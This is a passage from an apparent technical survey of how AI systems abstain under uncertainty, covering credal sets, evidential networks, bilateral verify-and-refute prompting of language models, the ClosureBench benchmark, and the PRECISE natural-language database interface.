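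Temperature scaling never changes which label a network ranks first, yet average accuracy was 91.4% with it and 92.7% for the ordinary network. This is probably because scaling changed the order in which the benchmark rejected the images.

### Do the intervals contain the right probabilities?

Hofman and colleagues also checked the intervals directly, using images that several people had labelled. If 12 of 15 annotators choose the same label, its probability is about 0.8. A good credal set contains the vote shares of all the labels.

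The sets mostly failed this test. On microscope images of mouse bone with three labels, the intervals from three ensemble-based methods contained the vote shares for only 3% to 5% of images and were 0.12 to 0.16 wide on average. On magnetic resonance scans rated for image quality, the relative-likelihood method's intervals contained the vote shares 83% of the time, but they were 0.67 wide, too wide to be very informative. The other two methods succeeded 23% and 27% of the time with intervals about 0.13 wide. With only about 15 votes per bone image, the vote shares are rough estimates, which may explain some of the failures. Even so, a system shouldn't treat an ensemble's intervals as reliable bounds on the true probabilities, because they show how much the ensemble's members differ.

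Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Löhr and colleagues corrupted microscope images of blood cells at increasing levels of severity. Accuracy fell considerably, but the intervals of the existing credal methods widened only slightly. Intervals based on similar training images widened much more. The method that produced them was also best at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.931 compared with 0.918 for the next-best credal method.

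### Tests of the interval rule

The most direct test of interval dominance used three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Manchingal and colleagues gave each model a set of adapters, small groups of extra weights trained while the main model stays fixed. The adapters differed in size, learning rate and training sample. For a multiple-choice question, each adapter gives every option a probability, and the system answers only if one option dominates all the others.

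The system answered 73% to 91% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model and the question set, and got 89% to 98% of those answers right. It returned an average of 1.1 to 1.5 options per question, so when it declined to choose one answer, it usually left a short list. When Manchingal and colleagues corrupted the text that accompanied the questions, the system answered fewer of them, but it still answered 65% to 71%, down from about 90%.

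For questions with free-text answers, the system groups answers that mean the same thing before applying the rule to the groups. At equal coverage, it was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than the competing methods, including semantic entropy. This is good evidence that the adapters' disagreement is informative for language models. The result doesn't show that the rule picks a sensible refusal rate, because the rate follows from the number and variety of the adapters.

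For images, the probly benchmark offers only an indirect hint. If two networks in an ensemble prefer different labels, no label can dominate all the others, so interval dominance always refuses. But Hofman and colleagues report that all the networks prefer the same label for most images, whether familiar or not. A score that is zero whenever the networks agree was worse than the entropy-based score at recognising unfamiliar plants and animals. With the deep ensemble, its AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.815 for the entropy-based score. Interval dominance might do better than the first score because it also refuses some images on which the networks agree, but it could well answer many unfamiliar images.

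In work from October 2026, Löhr and colleagues use credal sets to make decisions, but their system never abstains, so it doesn't test the rule. It considers the worst distribution in the credal set and picks the prediction that limits large losses under it. On corrupted images of tissue, its worst losses were as low as or lower than those of the other methods, and it increased the average loss only slightly.

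Their driving simulation shows the benefit of intervals more clearly. A car can take a long, safe route or a short one across three dangerous squares, which leads to a crash on about 27% of drives. Suppose the data contain three uneventful crossings of one dangerous square. The best estimate of its crash probability is 0, but any value up to 0.54 is at least a tenth as likely. An agent that relied on the best estimate took the short route as long as the data contained no crash, even though it was trying to avoid large losses. The agent with credal sets took the safe route every time. Taking the detour, like refusing to answer, means accepting a known loss to avoid a risk that the data can't rule out.

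### Evidential networks

Ensembles take a lot of computation, so evidential networks try to measure ignorance with a single network. For each label, the network outputs an amount of evidence, which works like a count of similar examples. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, give the standard formulas. With K labels and evidence e_k for label k,

a_k = e_k + 1, A = a_1 + … + a_K, p_k = a_k / A, vacuity = K / A.

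The numbers a_k define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over label probabilities. It becomes more concentrated as their total, A, grows. With two labels and no evidence, each label gets a probability of 0.5 and the vacuity is 1. If each label instead has evidence of 49, the probabilities stay at 0.5 but the vacuity falls to 0.02. The network can therefore, in principle, distinguish missing evidence, as with the unrecorded birthday, from conflicting evidence, as with the ambiguous stroke.

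Critics doubt that training gives the evidence this meaning. A common training loss is the squared error of the probabilities plus the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)/(A + 1) over all labels, where A increases with the total evidence. For two labels at 0.5, the second term is 0.167 when A is 2 and 0.005 when A is 100. The network can therefore reduce its loss by outputting more evidence, however few examples it has seen. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites a proof that the distributions with the lowest loss concentrate on a single point, where the measured ignorance is zero. Developers usually add a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong labels, but the result then depends on the penalty's strength. Hayta and colleagues also cite the objection that the measured ignorance need not disappear even with unlimited training data.

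In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) train several evidential networks from different random starting points and form a credal set from their predictions. Ignorance shows up as disagreement between the networks. If total uncertainty is above a limit, the system abstains and reports whether the cause is ignorance or ambiguity. Otherwise it returns a set of labels meant to contain the right one with high probability.

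Caprio and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar images on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But this version needs a small ensemble, so it loses much of the reduction in computation that motivated evidential networks. Its guarantee also assumes that the credal set contains the true process behind the data, and the test with human votes suggests this can be a strong assumption.

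Hayta and colleagues respond by simplifying the training. They apply an ordinary loss to the probabilities p_k and prove that the difference from the evidential loss shrinks as the evidence grows. A softmax classifier is then a special case where a_k is the exponential of the logit. On recordings of spoken commands, the simplified networks, including softmax, were about as good at selective prediction as full evidential learning. This result supports plain softmax at least as much as evidential networks. An ordinary loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not train the network to make the total A reflect how much the network has seen.

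*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, which concerns clicks on search results, defends evidential learning more modestly, as a useful heuristic. It adds a term that rewards spreading probability over several explanations, and stops training before the distribution collapses. That may work in some applications, but in the probly benchmark both evidential methods on ImageNet did worse than the ordinary network at refusal and at recognising unfamiliar images. The posterior network had the lower scores of the two. Caprio and colleagues build on this kind of network, but Hofman and colleagues did not test the credal version.

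### Agreement between checkpoints

Some developers use a substitute for an ensemble that takes even less compute. They save copies of one network during training, called checkpoints, and treat the share that agree on an answer as the confidence in that answer. In *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation*, Zakrzewski, Shpir and colleagues (2026) compared this measure with softmax confidence on a task where a network searches a three-dimensional scan of a room for the object that a phrase describes.

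The test had 9,508 phrases. For 1,759 of them, the room contained only one object of the right kind, such as a single chair. For the other 7,749, it contained several, so the network had to work out which one a phrase like "the chair by the window" meant. Both scores applied to the same answers, which came from the last of ten checkpoints.

| Measure | One object of the kind | Several objects of the kind |
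| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 37.7% |
| AUROC for errors, softmax | 0.843 | 0.747 |
| AUROC for errors, agreement | 0.868 | 0.709 |
| Calibration error, softmax | 0.068 | 0.102 |
| Calibration error, agreement | 0.041 | 0.272 |

Agreement among the ten checkpoints was slightly better than a softmax threshold on the easy phrases and worse on the hard ones. All ten agreed on a hard phrase 18.4% of the time, and 35.3% of those answers were wrong. The softmax threshold had an error rate of 29.4% at the same coverage. Testing only on the easy phrases would have made agreement look like the better score.

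The checkpoints all come from one training run, so later ones can inherit the mistakes of earlier ones. Counting votes also discards the probabilities, so a checkpoint that barely prefers one chair counts as much as one that is almost certain. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this shortcut than against ensembles of separately trained networks. Zakrzewski and colleagues recommend saving the softmax probabilities where possible and, if only the checkpoints' answers are available, setting the threshold on the hard phrases. A threshold set on all phrases would let through a much larger share of the easy ones, because the checkpoints were unanimous on 60% of those.

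## Asking a language model separately for proof and for disproof

Most of the intervals in the previous section came from several networks or several copies of one network. A single language model can give a cruder pair of bounds if a program asks it two questions about each claim. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use one prompt to ask whether the model can verify the claim and another to ask whether it can refute it. They call this bilateral evaluation and first presented it in 2025.

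### Four outcomes from two prompts

The program sends each prompt three times and takes the majority reply. The two results determine the verdict:

| Can the model verify the claim? | Can it refute the claim? | Verdict | As an interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | True | [1, 1] |
| No | Yes | False | [0, 0] |
| No | No | Gap: abstain | [0, 1] |
| Yes | Yes | Glut: abstain | [1, 0] |

The model can verify "penguins are birds" but not refute it, and can refute "penguins fly" but not verify it. Allen and colleagues' example of a gap is the claim that the discovery of America took place in 1492, which the model could neither verify nor refute because people disagree about who discovered America.

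The last column treats a successful verification as raising the lower bound from 0 to 1, and a successful refutation as lowering the upper bound from 1 to 0. As in a Logical Neural Network, a gap is the widest possible interval and a glut is a contradiction. But here each bound has only two values, so weak evidence looks the same as none, and there is no threshold a designer could adjust to make the classifier answer more or fewer questions.

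The four outcomes match the values of a logic that the philosopher Nuel Belnap described in 1977. As *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) explains, these values record what a computer has been told about a statement: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither. According to *Multiple-valued Logics*, the logic was motivated by the problem of a computer that receives reports from several fairly reliable informants and may be told first that a statement is true and later that it is false.

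In classical logic, a contradiction makes everything provable. "Valium is addictive" implies "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese." If "Valium is not addictive" also holds, it rules out the first option, so the moon must be made of cheese. Belnap's logic blocks this last step because a statement can be both true and false, so showing that it is false doesn't rule out that it is also true.

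*Knowing When Not to Answer* subtracts a score for contradicting evidence from a score for supporting evidence. The result is zero both when there is no evidence (a gap) and when there is equally strong evidence on both sides (a glut). Averaging two bounds can also hide this difference.

A gap can occur even when no facts are missing. If three of five patients improved, neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is true. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) gave 100 such cases to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and offered "neither" as an answer. On average, the models chose "neither" for both sentences in only 5% of cases. They called the negative sentence false 84% of the time.

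### Results on GPQA and SimpleQA

Allen and colleagues tested bilateral evaluation on claims from two question sets. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions on topics from history to video games. They took 400 questions with proposed answers from each set, and half of the answers were correct. The wrong answers for GPQA came from its own incorrect options, and those for SimpleQA came from GPT-4o Mini.

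GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick were the large "flagship" models, and GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout were the smaller ones. Each model received three kinds of prompt: a direct question, instructions to reason step by step, and the same instructions with worked examples. The baseline used a single prompt that asked whether the answer was true or false.

The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "true" and "false". A label's F1 score combines how often the system is correct when it uses the label with how often it uses the label when it should. For bilateral evaluation, macro-F1 covers only the claims the system answered.

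| Claims | Models | Macro-F1, one prompt | Macro-F1, two prompts | Coverage, two prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | Flagship | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | Flagship | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

The average gain was about 6 points, and coverage fell by 46 points. Bilateral evaluation also used about twice as many tokens and took 2.6 to 3 times as long, typically more than 30 seconds per claim instead of about 12.

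Not every model benefited. GPT-4o Mini scored lower on GPQA with two prompts than with one under all three prompting methods, although it abstained on 31% to 56% of the claims. When it reasoned step by step without examples, it judged only 2% of the claims true, although half were true.

### A baseline that never abstains

This comparison is an unfair test of the method as a way to abstain, because the baseline had to answer every claim, and any policy that recognises hard cases and drops them will tend to score higher on the rest. Allen and colleagues didn't try a confidence threshold at equal coverage. They object that language models' confidence scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold depends mainly on how well the scores rank the answers.

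The models seem to have abstained on hard claims. If macro-F1 is taken as a rough approximation of accuracy, the flagship models would make about 37 errors per 100 GPQA claims with one prompt (the baseline). With two prompts (bilateral evaluation), they would answer 59 of those claims and make about 18 errors. If the two methods agree on those 59, the baseline's other 19 errors fall among the 41 refused claims, an error rate of 46%, which is little better than chance.

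The remaining answers are still too unreliable for many uses. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a refusal, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, those 18 errors and 41 refusals add up to 221. The total would be about 370 with the single prompt, but only 100 if every claim were refused.

A better test would compare the methods at the same coverage. Moon counts the questions a model declines, withholds the same number of answers, starting with the lowest confidence scores, and compares how many correct answers each method withholds. Manchingal and colleagues call matched coverage the only fair way to compare a rule that sets its own coverage with methods that need a threshold. For bilateral evaluation, the threshold could apply to the share of "true" replies across six runs of the simple prompt, since the two-prompt method also makes six calls.

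It is hard to predict whether asking separately for proof and disproof would work better than scoring answers by their likelihood. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared likelihood scores with a related method, in which a model checks its own answer. Each method was used to choose which 80% of questions Qwen-7B would answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the error rate on those answers was 27.1% with the self-check and 36.9% with the average likelihood of the answer. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the error rate was 39.5% with the self-check, 44.4% with average likelihood and 37.5% with total likelihood.

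How well a confidence threshold works also varies greatly between models. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) kept only the 30% of answers with the highest confidence. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 92.7% to 98.7% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 85.3% to 55.1%.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) lets the two sides respond to each other. One model defends an answer with a list of smaller claims, and a second model challenges the weakest of them. The system reports the answer only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it. On GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 answered 77% of questions this way and got 84.2% of those right. The accepted answers were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the rest. With weaker pairs of models on Humanity's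 Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, this gap disappeared or reversed. The paper also tests competing methods, but each had its own cut-off, such as unanimity among eight samples, so they weren't compared at equal coverage either.

### Gluts that depend on the prompt

Allen and colleagues read a glut as a sign that the model's knowledge is contradictory, and a gap as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. If that is right, a system could, for example, send gluts to an expert and search for documents to fill gaps.

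But prompt wording had a large effect on both. Averaged over the six models and both sets of claims, direct prompts produced gluts 10% of the time and gaps 21% of the time. With instructions to reason step by step, gluts rose to 46% and gaps fell to 7%. The longer refutation prompt tells the model to build a case that the answer is wrong, while the longer verification prompt tells it to look for supporting evidence and not for faults. Many gluts may therefore show only that the model can argue either side when told to.

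On SimpleQA with step-by-step prompts, the two GPT models produced gluts for 59% of claims and almost no gaps, while the two Claude models produced gluts for 20% and gaps for 30%. A system that sent gluts to an expert would therefore send about three times as many claims with the GPT models as with the Claude models.

### Checking a medical knowledge base

Bilateral evaluation can also supply facts to a program that reasons with rules. Allen and colleagues proved that the reasoning remains sound and complete if each statement keeps the same value throughout. The program therefore stores the model's first verdict on each statement and reuses it. The proof covers only the logical steps, so the model's verdicts can still be wrong.

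The program was demonstrated on a medication-safety knowledge base that began with 228 asserted statements: 200 facts about drugs and 28 general rules, some of them deliberately false. The program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o separately to verify and to refute each one. It found 92 gluts (statements both verified and refuted) and 2 gaps (statements neither verified nor refuted).

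One false rule stated that benzodiazepines are not addictive. Because Valium is a benzodiazepine, the program derived that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o couldn't verify this and refuted it, so the program recorded a glut. A correct rule, that benzodiazepines are sedatives, caused no conflict. Twenty-five of the gluts were false conclusions about opioids. In classical logic, one such conflict would have made every statement provable, but here the program could continue and list the disputed conclusions.

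These gluts arose because the model contradicted the knowledge base, whereas in the GPQA and SimpleQA tests the model both verified and refuted the same claim. The model's own verdict on Valium was simply "false". The demonstration therefore shows that GPT-4o can catch well-known medical errors, but a single true-or-false prompt might have caught them too. Allen and colleagues don't report how many false conclusions the program missed. The whole run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

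One gap concerned whether aspirin is safe for the heart. Allen and colleagues attribute it to real medical ambiguity, since low doses protect some patients while others face a risk of bleeding. They also warn that the model can't assess "Addictive(compound7)", because the name "compound7" means nothing to it. An awkwardly named property, they add, can produce a gap even when the model knows the relevant facts. A gap can thus result from ambiguity, ignorance or an input the model can't interpret, and the pair of replies isn't enough to determine which.

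### When "unknown" is the wrong answer

Abstaining on a gap makes sense under the open-world assumption, but under the closed-world assumption the system should answer "false". *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models can make this distinction when the prompt states which assumption applies.

In one scenario, Service F has passed its unit tests. A service may go into use if it has passed its tests and has approval, but the record contains nothing about approval for Service F. The right answer to "May Service F go into use?" is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under the local closed-world assumption, the record is treated as complete only for certain kinds of statement, so the answer depends on whether permission to go into use is one of them.

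The benchmark has 320 scenarios with three versions each, for a total of 960 questions. In 192 core scenarios, the right answer depends on the rule for missing facts. In the other 128, the facts determine the answer under any rule. A program that always used the same rule would get 70% of all questions right but would never get all three versions of a core scenario right.

| Model | All questions | Core scenarios with all three versions right | Local rule, right answer "false" | Local rule, right answer "unknown" |
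| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

Under the local rule, Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models always answered "unknown" when they should have. Their main mistake was answering "unknown" too often, even when the prompt declared the record complete for the statement in question. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made mistakes in both directions. Llama 4 Maverick's score was near-perfect, so unclear questions probably didn't cause the errors.

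The same mistake affected decisions. In another version of the test, the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the complete record meant they should deny it, Mistral Medium and the DeepSeek models asked for more information 21% to 23% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout 46% of the time. In a three-turn test, the prompt listed no kinds of record as complete in the first turn, all kinds in the second and only some in the third. In the third turn, some models switched from "false" back to "unknown" even though the shorter list still covered the question. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 4% of such cases and Llama 4 Scout in 97%.

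Belardinelli and colleagues generated the questions from templates and stated the rules explicitly, so real records with unclear coverage could be harder. They didn't test systems that translate a question into logic and pass it to a prover, but a short program produced their answer key. It derives what it can, checks for explicit denials and applies the stated rule to whatever is missing. A developer who knows which records are complete could use a similar program to apply the rule.

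## PRECISE: a database interface that rejects questions it cannot fully interpret

PRECISE, a program from the University of Washington, translates English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It first checks whether it can interpret the whole question, and rejects it if any word that matters has no place in the query. This kind of rejection is called structural refusal. A language model, by contrast, replies to almost any prompt, including one about a name it can't interpret, such as "compound7".

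In *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) justify the strictness by arguing that nobody would tolerate a mouse that usually responds correctly to a click but occasionally sends the user to a random place. They expect people to react even worse if an interface reports that a restaurant is open on Sunday and they find it closed.

### From a question to a query

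A relational database stores its data in tables. Suppose one table, called Job, has these invented rows:

| Description | Company | Platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | HP | Unix |
| System administrator | HP | Windows |
| Tester | IBM | HP |

Popescu and colleagues trace how PRECISE handles the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" PRECISE first splits the question into tokens, which are words or phrases listed in a lexicon. The lexicon links each token to the parts of the database it can stand for. Its names come from the database and its synonyms from WordNet, a general dictionary of word meanings. PRECISE drops "are", "the", "on" and "a", which add nothing to the query, and looks up the rest.

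| Token | Kind | Possible matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| what | value | an unknown Description |
| HP | value | Company = HP, or Platform = HP |
| job | table | Job |
| Unix | value | Platform = Unix |
| system | column | Platform |

The only ambiguous word is "HP", which can mean an employer or a type of computer. PRECISE resolves this with a maximum-flow algorithm, which calculates the most that can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacity. One unit flows from each of the three value tokens through a matching value and then through that value's column, and each column can carry only one unit.

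If PRECISE assigns "HP" to the Company column, it can assign "Unix" to Platform and "what" to Description, so all three value tokens have a column. If it assigns "HP" to Platform, "Unix" has no column left. PRECISE accepts an assignment only if every value token has a column, so "HP" must be the company. It also requires any column named in the question to receive a value token. Here that column is Platform, because the lexicon lists "system" as a synonym for it.

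PRECISE then checks that "job" names a table containing these columns. A separate parser determines which words belong together, or attach to each other. "HP" has to attach to "job", and "Unix" to "system". If these checks succeed, PRECISE has a valid mapping and writes the query:

SELECT DISTINCT Description FROM Job WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix'

With the rows above, the answer is "Developer". The whole process took about six seconds per question on average.

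### When PRECISE refuses and when it asks

PRECISE rejects "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because "neighborhood" isn't in its lexicon. Other systems of the time skipped unknown words, which is risky. A program that ignored "former" in "What are the former HP jobs?" would list the current ones.

A question can also fail when the program knows all its words. The geography database used in the tests records population density for states but not for cities, so "What is the population density of the major cities in the US?" has no valid mapping. *COVER* (Minock, 2017), a paper on a successor to PRECISE, gives the example of the population of the Ohio River. The database contains both populations and rivers but has no way to connect them.

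A question sometimes has two valid mappings. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", "systems analyst" may be a job title, or "systems" may be the field and "analyst" the title. PRECISE checks whether the resulting SQL queries are equivalent. If they aren't, it prompts the user to choose a reading instead of answering. Unlike a single confidence score, this procedure distinguishes a question with two readings from one with none.

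### What the theorem guarantees

Popescu and colleagues call a question semantically tractable if it meets three conditions:

- The program can divide it into different tokens that cover every word.
- At least one token is a question word, such as "what" or "which".
- The tokens have a valid mapping to the database. Each token matches a different element, each column token pairs with a value token attached to it, and each table token pairs with an attached column or value token. A value whose column the question doesn't name, like "HP" above, gets an unused column that fits.

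This is a simplified definition, and the program also handled some questions with repeated words, negation or totals.

The theorem states that, for a given lexicon and given attachments, PRECISE is sound and complete on tractable questions, meaning that it returns all the valid mappings and no others. It rejects every question that isn't tractable. Completeness matters because a program that overlooked the second reading of "systems analyst" would answer without asking the user which reading was meant. *Never the Number* (2026), on a modern assistant for business data, calls this the sharpest version of the argument that narrow coverage improves reliability.

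But a mapping is valid only relative to the lexicon and the attachments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the query matches what the user meant. Suppose the lexicon listed "HP" only as a company, and someone asked for "HP jobs", meaning work on HP computers. PRECISE would find only one valid mapping, so it would treat the question as unambiguous and list jobs at HP, which is consistent with the theorem.

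The user must also have the right idea of what the database contains. *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE* (Minock and Everling, 2015) gives the example of someone who asks for the titles of films directed by George Lucas and is disappointed by the answer, even though the query is correct, because they expected the list to include his student films.

### The results of 2003

Popescu and colleagues tested PRECISE on several hundred questions for each of three databases. Ray Mooney's research group had collected the questions for its own work, and an expert had written the correct SQL query for each. PRECISE answered 97% of the questions about restaurants, 88% of those about jobs and 77.5% of those about geography, and it made no mistakes.

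The two systems compared with PRECISE, one from Mooney's group that learned from examples and Microsoft's English Query, both made errors, partly because they ignored parts of questions they couldn't parse. English Query also mistook some counties for cities, although an undergraduate had spent over 15 hours per database customising it. PRECISE answered slightly fewer questions than the learning system but more than English Query.

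Popescu and colleagues then collected 70 new questions per database from graduate students at their university. The learning system's precision, the share of its answers that were correct, fell by 5.6% on average, while PRECISE again made no mistakes. This supports their argument that a change in the questions can't make a program less accurate if it learns nothing from earlier ones. The change should mainly affect how many questions the program refuses, but Popescu and colleagues don't report how many of the new ones PRECISE answered.

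Even if PRECISE answered all 70 questions about one database, its true error rate could be up to 4.2% at 95% confidence, by the zero-error calculation described earlier. If it answered 77.5% of them, as it did with the original geography questions, the limit would be about 5.4%. Pooling all 210 new questions lowers the limit to 1.4% at best, but only for the average error rate across the three databases.

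The paper also presents the 97%, 88% and 77.5% as the shares of questions that are semantically tractable. Popescu and colleagues measured this by running PRECISE and counting a question as tractable if the program returned an answer. The figures therefore measure the program's coverage well, but they are not independent evidence of how common tractable questions are. If a bug had made PRECISE reject a tractable question, that question would have counted as intractable.

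The "no mistakes" result depends on how answers were scored. Minock, who discussed the evaluation with Popescu, writes that an answer counted as correct if the right query was anywhere in the set the program returned. A user who gets two queries still has to recognise the right one.

### An attempt to repeat the results

Minock and Everling rebuilt PRECISE from the published descriptions and tested it on the geography questions. They left out those with superlatives, averages or negation, because the papers didn't explain how PRECISE handled them. Of the remaining 448 questions, their version answered 162, or 36%. It never returned a single wrong query, but it rejected the other 286 for these reasons:

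| Reason for rejection | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| No question word | 94 |
| Several different queries | 89 |
| No one-to-one match between phrases and database elements | 45 |
| A match, but not a valid one | 41 |
| Unknown word | 17 |

The original program would have asked the user to choose in the 89 cases with several queries. Even if the right query was always among the options, this would raise the share to only 56%, well below 77.5%. The low coverage may reflect differences between the two programs more than a flaw in the idea. Minock and Everling had to guess at several details, and after a long discussion with Popescu they built a new version that they describe as performing much better.

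COVER, which Minock presented two years later, extended the class of tractable questions and covered 780 of the 880 geography questions, or 89%. It returned about eight queries per question on average, though the median was two. Some of the higher coverage therefore requires more work from the user.

The lexicon also took more work than the 2003 paper suggests. When Minock and Everling generated synonyms automatically, many were irrelevant. WordNet lists 26 meanings of the noun "point", and one of them has "state" as a synonym, so a column for a state's lowest point could match the word "state". They ended up adding entries by hand. An irrelevant synonym can create false ambiguities and cause unnecessary refusals. If it leads to the only valid mapping, it can produce a wrong answer.

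### When the parser makes a mistake

The theorem takes the attachments as given, but in practice a statistical parser supplies them by choosing the most probable structure for each sentence. PRECISE therefore relies on the parser's estimates, even though it has no confidence threshold of its own.

In *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues (2004) tested how much this matters on 448 questions from ATIS, a standard collection of requests for air travel information. Their parser had learned from about 40,000 Wall Street Journal sentences, which contain few requests for flights. It mistook "list" in "List all flights" for a noun. In "What are flights from Boston to Chicago on Monday?", it attached "on Monday" to "Chicago".

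They corrected such errors in two ways. First, they used the lexicon, in which "on" can connect a flight with a day but not a city with a day. When a parse conflicts with the lexicon, PRECISE moves the phrase up the sentence's grammatical tree, one level at a time, to the first place that fits, so "on Monday" ends up attached to "flights". Second, they retrained the part of the parser that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 150 hand-labelled questions.

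| Parser | Right query among those returned | Right query if only one is allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 60.3% |
| With corrections from the lexicon | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Retrained | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Retrained, with corrections | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| All parsing errors corrected by hand | 95.8% | 91.9% |

A shorter paper by the same group, *PRECISE on ATIS* (2004), reports 93.8% as its main result. The best systems built specifically for ATIS reached 96.2%, but they needed far more preparation.

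With perfect parsing, the remaining failures came from gaps in PRECISE's knowledge. For example, it couldn't answer a request for flights leaving "after midnight Thursday" because it had no model of time for inferring that this means early Friday morning.

These percentages are shares of all questions, so they count both refusals and wrong queries as failures. With the original parser, 38.1% of questions failed. Popescu and colleagues say that PRECISE sometimes had to ask for a paraphrase and sometimes produced a wrong query because of parser errors, but they don't report how many questions got a wrong answer. The ATIS results therefore show how much bad parsing reduces coverage, but not how much it raises selective risk, which matters more for a system whose main claimed advantage is that it doesn't make mistakes.

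The lexicon can expose a parsing error only if the result makes no sense for the database. If the parser misread Minock's example "What is the largest city in the smallest state?" by attaching "largest" to "state" and "smallest" to "city", PRECISE could still find a valid mapping. The question would then pass every structural check, and the user would get the smallest city in the largest state.

### Refusals without an explanation

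When PRECISE can't interpret a question, it prompts the user to rephrase it. Rephrasing can help if the wording is the problem, but not if the database lacks the requested data, such as the population density of cities.

Researchers had studied this problem since the 1970s. *Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers* (Tennant, 1979) defined separate measures for the two kinds of limit. A system's conceptual coverage is the range of things it can answer questions about, and its linguistic coverage is the range of wordings it can handle.

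Tennant later tested PLANES, an interface to a database about aircraft, with users who knew nothing about its limits. Tennant, Ross and colleagues report in *Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding* (1983) that users often rephrased a question many times when the database had no data on the subject. Other questions failed only because of their wording. After a few failures, users concluded that PLANES understood very little and avoided many questions that it could have answered. As a result, they failed to solve many of their assigned problems, although Tennant had designed these to match fairly simple queries that PLANES could handle. The paper doesn't count the repeated attempts, so it is better evidence of how unexplained refusals do harm than of how often they do.

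The limits were also hard to guess. Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, lists twelve similar requests and challenges the reader to pick the five that PLANES interpreted correctly. It could interpret "What types of aircraft are there" but not "What planes do you know about".

Failures were common outside the laboratory too. In *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System* (1981), Damerau reports on a year of use by the planning department of White Plains, New York. Of 788 questions about land and buildings, the system completed 513, and 119 failed during word lookup. The staff knew the city's files very well. Most of the questions came from one employee, who could telephone the developers when none of his attempts worked.

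A more helpful refusal would give the reason. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, a survey by Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995), describes systems that showed the user whether a question failed because of an unknown word, complicated grammar or an unknown concept. It also explains how a program can detect some conceptual problems. Suppose a company's database has salaries only for employees, and its model of the business treats clients and employees as separate groups. A question about each client's salary requires a client to be an employee too, so the program can report the conflict.

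PRECISE could also give some reasons, because it can record which step failed. For the 94 questions without a question word in Minock and Everling's test, it could suggest starting with "what" or "which". Popescu and colleagues planned messages such as "please use simpler sentences". An unknown word is harder to explain. "Neighborhood" might be missing because the database has no such data, or because nobody entered it as a synonym for "district". The program can identify the unknown word but can't determine whether another word would work.

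EXACT, an interface to household appliances described in *A Reliable Natural Language Interface To Household Appliances* (Yates, Etzioni and Weld, 2003), separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. It connects PRECISE to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of commands to achieve a goal. If PRECISE can't interpret a request, EXACT asks the user to paraphrase it. If PRECISE can interpret the request but the planner can't find a way to carry it out, EXACT tells the user that the appliance can't do it. For example, this happens when a user asks to mute a call on a telephone without a mute function.

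In a test with a simulated telephone, EXACT chose a single interpretation for 50 of 61 requests (82%) and made no mistakes. With so few answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Yates and colleagues had removed 11 requests that only implied a goal, such as "It's too loud."

Tennant and colleagues wanted to prevent refusals altogether. In their NLMenu system, users built a question by choosing words and phrases from menus, which showed only those that could come next. Users couldn't enter a question that the system didn't understand, and they could see from the menus which subjects it didn't cover. In pilot studies, both experienced computer users and beginners solved all the test problems. The menus often didn't offer the wording they would have chosen, but they found the alternative without difficulty.

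## A business data assistant that answers only from a fixed set of question forms

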